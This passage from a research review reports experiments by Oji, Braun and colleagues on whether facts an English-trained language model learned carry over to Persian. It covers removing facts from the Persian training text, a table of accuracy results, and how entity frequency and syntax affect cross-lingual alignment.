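All of these experiments concern the form of the representations. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fact learned in one language becomes available in another by removing facts from the second language's training text. They started with an English model of 572 million parameters and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English to limit forgetting. English and Persian have different scripts and share almost no vocabulary.

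The test covers 500 facts in 20 relations, with five possible objects for each. The wrong options are close to the right one, such as a country's largest city other than its capital. The researchers trained separate models on different versions of the Persian text:

| Persian training text | Right in Persian | Right in Persian, of facts right in English | Right in Persian, of facts wrong in English |
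|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original English model) | 26% | 28% | 24% |
| Complete | 47% | 60% | 32% |
| Without sentences containing both subject and object | 40% | 49% | 30% |
| Without any sentence containing the subject | 32% | 40% | 24% |
| Those sentences replaced by neutral ones about the subject | 28% | 36% | 20% |
| Without a similar amount of other text | 47% | 62% | 30% |

The last row shows that removing text in general did no harm. Removing only the sentences that contain both subject and object was not enough to hide a fact, because the model still did better than the original English model on facts it got wrong in English. Oji and colleagues suspect that it inferred these facts from neighbouring sentences.

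The best estimate of transfer therefore comes from the model that never saw the subject in Persian. It got 40% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian, compared with 28% for the original model and 60% for the model trained on the complete text. By this rough comparison, transfer accounts for about 12 of the 32 points that Persian training added.

This may underestimate how much knowledge is available to both languages. If a model has never seen a person's name in Persian, it has only the spelling to match it to the English name. If the match fails, the model cannot use the English fact, even if its capital-of or birthplace operator works in both languages. Results got worse when the names were put back in neutral sentences. On Riemenschneider and Frank's account, this is still compatible with a failure to match names, because the sentences stated none of the subject's relations and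 so gave the model little basis for matching. Oji and colleagues suggest instead that the repetitive sentences led the model to form a shallow, Persian-only representation of the subject.

A fairer test of a shared operator would remove one fact about a person from the Persian text, including hints in neighbouring sentences. The model could still learn who the name refers to from the other facts, which would all remain. The order of training also matters, because a model that learns English first may share less between the languages than one that sees both from the start.

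### Which facts and languages are likely to be shared

Facts transferred to Persian much better when their subjects appeared often in the English text. When Oji and colleagues removed all Persian mentions of the subjects, facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions transferred hardly better than in the original English model. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million English mentions, the model got 46–51% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian.

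Facts about Iran and the Persian-speaking world were at a particular disadvantage. Their subjects had a median of 284 mentions in the English text, compared with 196,000 for globally known subjects, although both groups were about equally common in the Persian text. Of the facts the model knew in English, 25% transferred for Persian-related subjects and 42% for globally known ones. The 25% figure is based on only about 24 facts, because the model knew few Persian-related facts in English.

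When the wrong options were chosen at random, the order reversed, to 55% and 49%. A Persian name makes an Iranian city a good guess if the other options are outside Iran, so an easy test can make local facts look better shared across languages than they are.

An entity probably has to appear often in both languages for its representations to align. Riemenschneider and Frank predict weaker alignment for rarely mentioned entities and for languages with less training text, because the model sees too few of the relations that would identify an entity. A country appears in both languages with its capital, currency, neighbours and leaders. Two minor footballers from the same town and club might have almost the same relations, so a model would have little except their names to match each of them across languages.

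Languages with similar syntax tend to have more similar representations, even without common tokens or translated text. In Zhou and colleagues' separately trained models, representations were less similar between languages with greater syntactic distance (rank correlation −0.64) and more similar with more training text. But the edits that failed to carry over between Hindi and Urdu suggest that similar structure does not guarantee access to the same facts.
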